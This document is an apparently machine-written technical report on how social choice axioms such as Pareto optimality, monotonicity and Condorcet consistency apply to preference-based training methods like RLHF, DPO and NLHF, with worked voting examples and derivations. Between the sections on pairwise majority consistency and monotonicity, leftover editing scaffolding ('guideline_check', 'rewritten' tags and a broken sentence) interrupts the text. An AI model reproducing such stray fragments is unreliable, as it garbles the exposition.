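# When axiomatic guarantees about alignment algorithms predict real-world behaviour

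## What an axiomatic guarantee says

An axiomatic guarantee is a proof that an algorithm has a precisely stated property, called an axiom, on every input it accepts. Many of the axioms for group decisions come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into one collective decision. The theory long dealt mainly with voting. It now also covers AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because companies train language models on the judgments of many people, who disagree with each other. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a standard training method fails two basic axioms.

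A proof of this kind settles a mathematical question. Whether users of the trained model would notice a difference depends on facts about data, training and people that the proof assumes or leaves out.

### The basic vocabulary

The alternatives are the options under consideration, such as candidates in an election or possible responses to a user's prompt. A preference profile records each person's preferences between the alternatives. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns one result for the group, which may be a ranking, a single choice or a probability distribution over the alternatives. An axiom is a property that a rule satisfies only if it holds for every profile the rule accepts, so a single counterexample is enough to show that the rule violates the axiom.

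Pareto optimality (sometimes called unanimity) requires that if every voter prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which the voters are principles. If one response is both less helpful and more toxic than another, the helpfulness and toxicity principles both rank it lower, so a training method that scores it higher violates the axiom.

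A Condorcet winner is an alternative that wins a majority vote against each other alternative. If diners are choosing among pizza, soup and salad, and most prefer pizza to soup and most prefer pizza to salad, pizza is the Condorcet winner. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

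Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea to whole rankings. If the majority preferences form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. For example, if majorities prefer pizza to soup, soup to salad and pizza to salad, the rule must return pizza, soup, salad. The axiom does not apply when the majority preferences form a cycle.

text's absence of any, so none is added.
- The example stays because it makes the definition concrete.
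</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Monotonicity requires that if one person moves an alternative up in their ranking and nothing else changes, the chance that the rule selects it does not fall. If a diner moves soup from third place to second, for example, soup should not become less likely to be chosen. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) starts from monotonicity because this axiom "arguably captures part of what we mean by *alignment*".

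### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how a sensible rule can break one axiom while respecting another. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Three head-to-head contests summarise these rankings.

| Contest | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
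|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 | 0 |
| Blue against red | 3 | 2 |
| Blue against green | 3 | 2 |

The Borda rule gives an alternative one point each time a person prefers it to another alternative, then ranks the alternatives by their totals. Red gets five points against green and two against blue, for a total of seven. Blue gets three against each of the others, for a total of six. Green gets two, both against blue. So the Borda rule picks red, although three of the five people put blue first.

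The Borda ranking respects Pareto optimality in this example, since everyone prefers red to green and red finishes above green. It violates pairwise majority consistency, because the majorities rank the options blue, red, green, while the Borda rule ranks them red, blue, green. This one profile is enough to prove that the rule does not satisfy the axiom. Green has no prospect of winning, because everyone prefers red to it, yet including it changes the winner. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two.

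Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive. A defender of Borda would answer that nobody ranks red last, whereas two people rank blue last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and also report the standard complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over how to count votes, and gives an example with good arguments for each of two rival candidates. Proving that a rule violates an axiom is therefore not enough to show that the violation is a fault, which takes a further argument.

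### How language models learn from preferences

These questions reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

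The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected).

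In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. In Lambert's notation, a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Halpern and colleagues put β on the other side of the fraction, so a larger β means more drift. Anyone checking whether a system meets a condition on β has to look up which convention the theorem uses.

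Two relatives of RLHF recur in the axiomatic literature. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for a model such that people would not, on average, prefer any other model's responses; a parameter τ sets the strength of its drift penalty. RLHF, DPO and NLHF are all forms of what Lambert calls preference fine-tuning, which is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also teach the model to follow instructions and reinforce correct answers on tasks that a program can check. A theorem about any of these three methods does not cover those other stages.

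Bradley–Terry training is an aggregation rule as well as a statistical method, as the example of the five people shows. The formula assigns each response one score for everybody and treats disagreement as chance variation. Three in five people prefer blue to red, and three in five prefer blue to green, so blue's score should be about 0.4 points higher than each of the others. Red and green would then have equal scores, which implies an even split between them, but all five people prefer red to green. No set of scores reproduces all these choices, so training produces a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, this compromise ranks the colours in Borda order, with red on top. Ge and colleagues accept the statistical reading when annotators are all making noisy estimates of a common truth, but argue that axioms are a more suitable test when people differ because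 they hold different values.

### Three kinds of result

Most theorems in this literature prove that a particular rule satisfies or violates a particular axiom. Holliday and colleagues proved that DPO satisfies monotonicity whatever its drift parameter. They also proved that NLHF is monotone on all profiles if and only if τ is at least 3/8, and that the bound drops to 1/8 if every annotator ranks all the responses. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced NLHF, tested values between 0.005 and 0.02 and reported results for 0.008. That value is far below either bound, so monotonicity is not guaranteed there.

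Violations below the bound also occur with real preference data. Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people on average rank four responses to each prompt, and took the starting probabilities from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. On one prompt, with τ at 0.01, NLHF gives one of the responses a probability of 0.59. When one person moves that response up in their ranking, its probability falls to 0.45.

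Under an axiomatic guarantee, the property holds for every profile of the stated type, provided the parameters lie in the stated range and training reaches the optimum. Proving a violation takes only one input on which the property fails, and that input can be constructed for the purpose. Halpern and colleagues state Ge and colleagues' result on Pareto optimality as an existence claim of this kind: there exist a set of responses, a numerical description of each response, and a population of annotators for which a reward model that is linear in those numbers scores a response below one that everybody likes less. The proof does not show how often anything similar happens in real data.

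A guarantee is a conditional statement, so its assumptions deserve as much attention as its conclusion. The same survey notes that Bradley–Terry training does satisfy Pareto optimality when the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Both theorems use the same axiom and training objective, but they reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the reward model. Assumptions about the data can matter too. Holliday and colleagues treat DPO as a voting rule only on profiles where a chain of individual preferences leads from any response to any other. If everyone prefers one response to all the rest, the condition fails and the best-fitting score for that response is infinite. Of CoVal's 1,399 profiles, 1,320 meet the condition.

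A characterization goes further than a guarantee by proving that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies every axiom on a list. Kenneth May gave an early example in 1952, for majority rule. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, presents another, for groups that must decide several yes-or-no issues at once. Suppose that whether a person wants an issue approved never depends on how the other issues are decided, that every combination of decisions is possible, and that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Then the rule must be "voting by committees", in which each issue has its own list of winning coalitions and passes exactly when the people who favour it form one of them.

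Voting by committees is the only rule with those properties, yet, as the chapter notes, it generally fails Pareto optimality. A uniqueness result like this supports a rule only if the reader wants every property on the list and none that the list omits. The same caution applies to maximal lotteries, the rule that NLHF approaches as its drift penalty shrinks. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for alignment partly because they are the only rule that satisfies a particular set of axioms. But maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, and Holliday and colleagues reply that those axioms are "not clearly more compelling than monotonicity".

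An impossibility theorem proves that no rule satisfies all the axioms on a list. Kenneth Arrow's is the most famous, but Amartya Sen's liberal paradox of 1970 is simpler. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one controversial book between them. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than leave it to Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person decides about their own reading, "nobody reads it" must rank above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" must rank above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so Pareto optimality requires that ranking too, and the three rankings form a cycle. Therefore no rule that accepts every profile of preferences can respect both personal liberty and unanimous preference.

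This proof also relies on a constructed profile, in which people care what others read. A group without such preferences may never face the conflict. Ge and colleagues proved an impossibility result closer to RLHF. If reward is a linear function of a response's features, no rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair can be Pareto optimal. Here too, any such rule must fail on some profile, but how often it fails in practice has to be measured.

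### What it means for a result to predict behaviour

In the rest of this report, a guarantee or a violation "predicts behaviour" when its assumptions hold in the real system, violations are frequent and large enough to notice, and the property bears on something people care about. A theorem can be correct without meeting all three conditions.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran an experiment whose design almost guaranteed that the assumptions held. They used standard RLHF to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons drawn from a simulated population with the colour preferences above. The model learned to answer "red" with probability close to 1, as the Borda calculation implies. Training with a method built to imitate maximal lotteries produced "blue" with similarly high probability. But the test used only one prompt and three one-word answers. In ordinary training, a preference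 between two responses can also change the probability of a third that resembles one of them. Holliday and colleagues deliberately leave this effect out of their theorems to isolate the aggregation.

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a violation rate, the share of profiles on which a rule breaks an axiom. For NLHF, the theorem proves that monotonicity can fail at any τ below 1/8. Holliday and colleagues measured how often it does fail, using the CoVal profiles in which one person's change of mind can move a response's probability by at least one percentage point. At τ = 0.01, about 5% of these profiles contained a monotonicity violation of at least that size. At τ = 0.1, which is still below the bound, none did. The size of violations has to be measured separately, because a violation rate doesn't distinguish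 trivial violations from severe ones. Across the methods and axioms that Holliday and colleagues tested, where violations occurred, the median shift in probability from one person's change was mostly between 0.05 and 0.1.

The practical value of a guarantee that holds likewise depends on how often the rule people would otherwise use breaks the axiom. Caiata and colleagues tested rules for electing committees on an axiom called justified representation. It requires that whenever a large enough group of voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of them approves of someone on the committee. Several rules provably satisfy the axiom. The Borda rule has no such proof, but its violation rate, averaged over many kinds of electorate, rounded to zero, compared with about 5% for committees picked at random. Switching from Borda to a rule with the guarantee would therefore prevent almost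 no violations, though it would often change the winners. On a scale where 0 means that two rules always elect the same committee, Borda differs by 0.27 from the method of equal shares, which has the guarantee, and by 0.71 from a random choice.

Whether the property matters to people is the hardest condition to measure, and researchers disagree about how much weight rare failures deserve. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) describes two reactions to a voting method that breaks a basic axiom. One is that the failure is a serious problem "if and only if violations are sufficiently frequent". The other is that even a rare failure reveals a misconceived principle of selection, which makes the method's ordinary results suspect too. Halpern and colleagues take a position near the second when they defend the study of unanimity: annotators will seldom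 agree perfectly, but a method that overrides them when they do has ignored the strongest signal they could send. A low count of violations would therefore reassure someone who holds the first view but would not answer the second view's objection to the principle.

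## Identify the rule that a training method implements

Axioms describe aggregation rules, but developers who train language models rarely choose a rule explicitly. They choose a loss function, a way of picking which responses to compare and a way of recording the results, and these choices determine the rule. Two pipelines both called RLHF can implement different rules and satisfy different axioms. Anyone applying a theorem to a real system therefore has to work out which rule the system implements first.

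### Why Bradley–Terry training gives a Borda ranking

In the example of the five people and three colours, Bradley–Terry training agreed with the Borda rule. This holds in general, and the proof is short. Fix one prompt and a finite set of responses. Assume that data are unlimited, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Training minimises

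L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses.

For each rival z, the score r(y) appears in two terms, one for the people who prefer y and one for the people who prefer z. Differentiating both and using P(y, z) + P(z, y) = 1 leaves σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum these differences sum to zero, so for each response y

Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

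with both sums over every z other than y. The left side is y's Borda score, measured in shares of people. The right side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts. Training gets each response's total right, even if it gets the individual contests wrong.

The last step is to show that rewards and Borda scores rank responses in the same order. Let f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), now summing over every response z, including y. The logistic function σ is increasing, so f is too. In f(r(y)), the term for z = y is σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r(y)) is y's Borda score plus 1/2. This holds for every response y, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

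For the colours, the Borda scores in shares are 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.55, 1.24 and 0.

| Contest | Actual share | Share the fitted rewards imply |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But red's two shares add up to 140% in both columns, and the totals for blue and green also match.

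Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generates the preferences. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and three co-authors proved the match with Borda for voters who submit rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers.

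Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, because a Borda score counts how many people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. This helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. The researchers contrast this with fitting numerical ratings by least squares, which recovers the average benefit across users.

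*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the theorem to predict that the loss function can make models feel like "the safe average", even without safety training. This fits Borda's tendency to rank broadly acceptable answers highly. But safety training can produce the same blandness, so blandness in a deployed model is weak evidence about which rule its training implements.

### How sampling and labelling change the rule

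The proof assumed that annotators compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove a version in which candidates are drawn from a sampling distribution. A response's Borda score is then the chance that a random person prefers it to a random draw from that distribution. The distribution can change which response wins. Suppose red and blue are equally common among the sampled colours. Red has the highest Borda score only if green makes up more than 20% of the samples. Below that, blue wins, even though people's preferences are the same. Developers often sample candidates from the language model itself, so the Borda scores depend on how often the model already gives each answer.

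The effect is stronger when annotators never compare some pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers a Condorcet cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards rank A highest. If they compare only B with C and C with A, then by the same reasoning B ranks highest.

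The result also depends on how developers record the answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and treat the minority's labels as noise. P(y, z) is then always 0 or 1, and the left side of the central equation is the number of contests that y wins. Training therefore implements the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so the same five people and the same loss function now produce blue instead of red.

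*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this version satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires any Condorcet winner to come first. When everyone has a complete ranking, Condorcet consistency holds because a Condorcet winner wins every contest and no other response can. Pareto optimality likewise holds because, if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats.

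When a response wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to their loss, which guarantees a finite optimum and preserves the order of the responses.

A majority label is the same for a 51–49 split as for a 99–1 split, and it requires several annotators for each pair. Xiao and colleagues name the extra annotators and data as the main limitation of their proposal.

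### Maximal lotteries and NLHF

NLHF doesn't fit scores, so the Borda proof doesn't cover it. Without its drift penalty, it optimizes for the distribution over responses that does best against the strongest opposing distribution. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this distribution is a maximal lottery.

To define one exactly, let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if

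Σ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y,

where the sum runs over x. In other words, a response drawn from p at least breaks even, on average, against any fixed rival. It then also breaks even against any mixture of rivals. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a distribution exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

Majority preferences form a cycle if, for example, 40% of people rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 25% rank C, A, B.

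| Contest | Share for the first | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 0.30 |
| B against C | 75% | 0.50 |
| C against A | 60% | 0.20 |

Breaking even against A requires C's expected gain to cancel B's expected loss, so 0.20 p(C) = 0.30 p(B). The condition is 0.30 p(A) = 0.50 p(C) against B, and 0.50 p(B) = 0.20 p(A) against C. The solution is to choose A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Each response's probability equals the margin in the contest between the other two.

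The Borda scores are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, so the Borda rule picks B. The maximal lottery gives B the least probability of the three. Under the Copeland rule, all three tie with one win each.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained models on a cycle of preferences over three colours, with equal shares. The method designed to imitate maximal lotteries returned each colour about a third of the time. Standard RLHF settled on green every time, although the preferences did not favour it.

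Pásztor and colleagues object to randomness where users need consistent answers. They propose a game in which one policy answers first and a second then tries to improve on the answer. Without penalties, the first policy can choose a single response, the one whose lowest vote share in any contest is highest. In this cycle that is A, with a minimum of 40%, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C.

The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries is a characterization that Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, restate it for electorates with a finite number of voters. Given some mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two axioms:

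- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups would both choose a certain lottery, the combined group may choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if everyone ranks some alternatives next to each other, as variants of one option, adding variants does not change the probability of anything else. The variants share their option's probability in the proportions the rule would choose if they were the only alternatives.

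For example, suppose a rule gives a and b half each, and would give b twice as much as its variant b′ if only those two were available. With all three available, it must give 1/2 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/6 to b′.

The colours show how Borda fails composition-consistency. All five people rank red and green next to each other, so green counts as a variant of red. Yet adding green changes the Borda winner from blue to red. The maximal lottery is blue with or without green.

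Dropping either axiom allows other rules. Picking a person at random and using their favourite satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Cubing every margin before computing the lottery satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. Brandl and Brandt also prove that, under the same background conditions, no deterministic rule can satisfy population-consistency together with a weaker axiom about variants, so satisfying both requires the randomness that Pásztor and colleagues dislike.

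Two details limit how far the theorem applies to language models. First, it requires infinitely many possible alternatives, but responses up to a maximum length are finite in number. Brandl and Brandt show that other rules can satisfy both axioms in the finite case, although they choose only approximately maximal lotteries. Second, the protection against variants covers only exact ones. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-duplicate can change the lottery, however close the duplicate is.

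### How the starting model enters the result

A voting rule takes only preferences as input. DPO also takes the starting model's probabilities, as do RLHF and NLHF with their penalties. I write ρ(x) for the probability that the starting model gives to a response x.

DPO's optimum has a closed form, which Holliday and colleagues derive by a change of variables. Let c(x, y) be the number of annotators who prefer x to y, and π(x) the trained model's probability for x. DPO maximises

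Σ c(x, y) log σ(β [log(π(x)/ρ(x)) − log(π(y)/ρ(y))]).

Now define u(x) = (π(x)/ρ(x))^β. The logistic term becomes u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths u in place of rewards, where a strength is the exponential of a reward. The best u is therefore the set of strengths that Bradley–Terry training would fit to the same comparisons. Solving for π gives

π(x) = ρ(x) u(x)^(1/β) / Σ ρ(z) u(z)^(1/β).

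DPO multiplies each response's starting probability by a power of its fitted strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. RLHF with the same β has the same optimum if its reward model can assign any score to each response.

The colour example shows how much the starting model can matter. The fitted strengths are about 4.69 for red, 3.46 for blue and 1 for green. Suppose the starting model outputs red 10% of the time, blue 60% and green 30%. With β = 1, the trained model outputs blue 73% of the time and red only 16%, although red has the highest Borda score. With β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, the strengths are raised to the tenth power and red rises to 78%. In both cases, red's probability grows by the largest factor. The Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to their starting probabilities, but it determines the order of the final probabilities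 only if the starting probabilities are equal or the penalty is weak enough.

IPO, a relative of DPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which changes the rule again. Holliday and colleagues show that, when annotators submit complete rankings, IPO multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(ηB), where B is the response's Borda score and η is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. This rule is called proportional Borda. If η stays fixed, it satisfies positive involvement, the axiom that adding a person who ranks a response first never lowers that response's probability. DPO violates the axiom because the new person's ranking of the other responses also changes the fitted strengths. IPO can violate it too, because η falls when a person joins, so a newcomer who ranks x first and y second can shrink x's advantage over y. Holliday and colleagues also describe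 Borda-IPO, a modified loss that keeps η fixed and therefore satisfies the axiom.

The penalty can also make NLHF lose the Condorcet consistency of maximal lotteries. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. Under Holliday and colleagues' formula for NLHF's solution, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/(2τ)), which is about 268,000 at τ = 0.008. If the starting model makes A a million times less likely than B, A still ends up with a probability of only 21%. Gaps this large occur with full-length responses. On one prompt from the CoVal dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's relative probabilities for the four candidate responses ranged from 0.96 down to about 10⁻¹⁰.

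### Whether single labels explain RLHF's success

RLHF works well even though it implements the Borda rule, which violates the majority axioms. Xiao and colleagues argue that real data rarely look like the data in the theorems. Labels are expensive, so developers usually pay for only one per comparison, and the paper assumes that exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses. Every P(y, z) is then 0 or 1, just as with majority-vote labels, so ordinary training coincides with the Copeland version. Under this assumption, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. The paper offers this as a theoretical explanation of RLHF's strong performance.

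The mathematics is sound once a small penalty keeps the scores finite, but the conclusion depends on how "majority" is defined. Xiao and colleagues define P(y, z) as the proportion of recorded comparisons that favour y. With one label per pair, the majority is therefore one person's preference. If 60% of the population prefer A to B, that label will favour B 40% of the time, and the theorem guarantees that training will still follow it.

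The errors accumulate over several pairs. Suppose 60% of the population prefers A to B, 60% prefers B to C, and 60% prefers A to C, and a different random person labels each pair. All three labels match the majorities only 22% of the time. They form a cycle 24% of the time, and otherwise give a wrong ranking. A wins both its contests 36% of the time. With nine responses and the same 60–40 splits, the population's Condorcet winner would win all eight of its contests less than 2% of the time.

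Sometimes one person labels all the pairs for a prompt. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of labelers ranking four to nine responses at once. If a single labeler does this, the labels contain no cycle and the "majority ranking" is that labeler's own ranking, so Condorcet consistency means only that training puts that person's favourite response first.

Under the paper's single-label assumption, RLHF violates Pareto optimality. If A is labelled better than B, B better than C and C better than A, training gives all three responses equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of A and B favours A. There is only one such comparison, so we can learn as little about the population from the violation as from the guarantees.

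An experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows that collecting one label per comparison is not enough to make RLHF follow the majority. Each comparison in their colour dataset had one person's label, but RLHF still chose red. The dataset had only three distinct pairs, so each pair received roughly 680 labels, and training averaged them. This result is consistent with the theorem, which allows only one label per pair in total.

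Real datasets seldom repeat a pair of responses exactly. But a useful reward model gives similar scores to similar responses, so it pools labels across similar pairs, which moves the result back towards averaged preferences and the Borda count. A reward model that treated every response separately would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it would learn nothing about unlabelled responses.

Agreement among annotators is a simpler explanation. Halpern and colleagues note that these methods have succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If 95% of people agree on each pair, a single label is usually right, and Borda and Copeland will usually pick the same winner. The majority axioms matter most where people are divided, which is also where a single label is least reliable.

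Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets, and recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators per pair. The advice is sounder than the explanation, although close splits need many annotators. With a 60–40 split, the majority of five random annotators matches the overall majority 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time. Later work can easily omit whose majority the result refers to. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, summarises the result only as RLHF satisfying both axioms when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

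### Methods, rules and axioms

The table applies when training reaches its optimum and the model can treat each response separately. Without the second condition, even Pareto optimality can fail, as Ge and colleagues proved for linear rewards. Except where noted, the axioms refer to the preferences of the people who supplied the data.

| Method | Rule it implements | Axioms it satisfies | Axioms it violates |
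|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards, all pairs equally common | Borda | Pareto optimality, monotonicity, population-consistency | Pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency, composition-consistency |
| Bradley–Terry rewards, majority-vote labels | Copeland | Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency | Population-consistency |
| Bradley–Terry rewards, one label per pair | Copeland, applied to the labels | Pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency, for the labels only | Pareto optimality, for the labels |
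| DPO | Starting probabilities times a power of the fitted strengths | Monotonicity | Positive involvement, Condorcet consistency |
| IPO, complete rankings | Proportional Borda, with η falling as annotators are added | Monotonicity | Positive involvement, Condorcet consistency |
| Borda-IPO | Proportional Borda, with η fixed | Monotonicity, positive involvement | Condorcet consistency |
| NLHF without a penalty | Maximal lotteries | Condorcet consistency, population-consistency, composition-consistency | Monotonicity |
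| NLHF with a penalty | A compromise between maximal lotteries and the starting model | Monotonicity, if τ is at least 3/8 | Positive involvement, Condorcet consistency |

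## Check the guarantee against the space of possible responses

Theorems about voting rules usually assume a short list of candidates, all of whom every voter can rank. A language model can answer a prompt in an enormous number of ways, and annotators see only a few of them. A property that holds for the responses they compared may fail when someone adds another response, or when the reward model scores one that nobody has compared.

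### From a ballot to an open-ended set

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, describe how RLHF differs from the standard theory, which assumes a fixed group of voters who rank every alternative. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small subset of the responses, each response reaches few annotators, and the annotators may not represent the wider population. An election ends with one or more winners, whereas a reward model must be able to score any response, including those written after training. Halpern and colleagues add that the model must also generalise from a curated set of prompts to the prompts users write.

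Some axioms, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, have no clear counterpart when the goal is to score responses rather than pick one. Dai and Fleisig restate other axioms to cover unseen cases. Their version of unanimity applies to every possible response and to the whole population the annotators come from. If everyone in that population would score one response more than ε points above another, the reward model must do so too. A proof about a fixed list of responses doesn't establish this stronger property.

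A restated axiom can also differ from the original in substance. Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency compares people's average scores, which they describe as capturing majority preference. But if two people prefer A by one point and a third prefers B by five, B has the higher average score even though the majority prefers A. Anyone relying on a guarantee of "Condorcet consistency" for a reward model should check which definition the proof uses.

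### How a paraphrase can change the winner

Clones are alternatives that everyone ranks next to each other, such as two wordings of the same answer. They are the same as the variants in the composition-consistency axiom. A voting rule satisfies independence of clones, an axiom Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, if adding a clone of one alternative never changes whether a different alternative wins. The Borda rule violates this axiom too, so adding a single paraphrase can change its winner.

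Suppose 20 people compare three answers to a request for a weekend trip. Six rank them beach, city, mountains; five rank them city, beach, mountains; three rank them city, mountains, beach; and six rank them mountains, beach, city. Beach beats city by 12 votes to 8 and mountains by 11 to 9, while city beats mountains by 14 to 6. Now suppose there is also a paraphrase of the mountain answer. Everyone ranks the two mountain answers next to each other, and ten people prefer each wording.

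| Response | Borda points, three responses | Borda points, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Beach | 23 | 34 |
| City | 22 | 36 |
| Mountains | 15 | 25 |
| Mountains, reworded | – | 25 |

The paraphrase makes city the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about beach, city or mountains. City gains more than beach because it beats the mountain answers by a wider margin, and the paraphrase makes that margin count twice. Bradley–Terry training would rank the responses in the same order if every pair were compared equally often.

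Clones are rare on ballots but common in generated text. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's probability often concentrates around a few kinds of answer, each worded in many ways. Developers can often merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle because annotators may slightly prefer one to another and no sharp line separates a paraphrase from a different answer. The number of wordings in the sample reflects both what people want and how developers generated and filtered the responses.

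### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extends the axiom to near-copies. It represents each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores by as little as desired and gives the two neighbours nearly equal scores. The paper proves that standard Bradley–Terry training with a small penalty on large scores fails this test, and proposes a weighted version that passes it.

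To compute the weights, take the whole space of possible responses and assign each point in it to the nearest response in the dataset. A response's weight, w, is the share of the space assigned to it. Training then minimises

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

plus a weighted penalty on large scores. As before, P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The resulting rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score, Σ w(z) P(y, z), so two near-copies roughly share the influence that one response would have had.

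Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses in a square whose sides have length 1. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the weight of the nearby response at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. Together these two weigh 0.42, close to the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone. The weights at (0, 0) and (1, 0) fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

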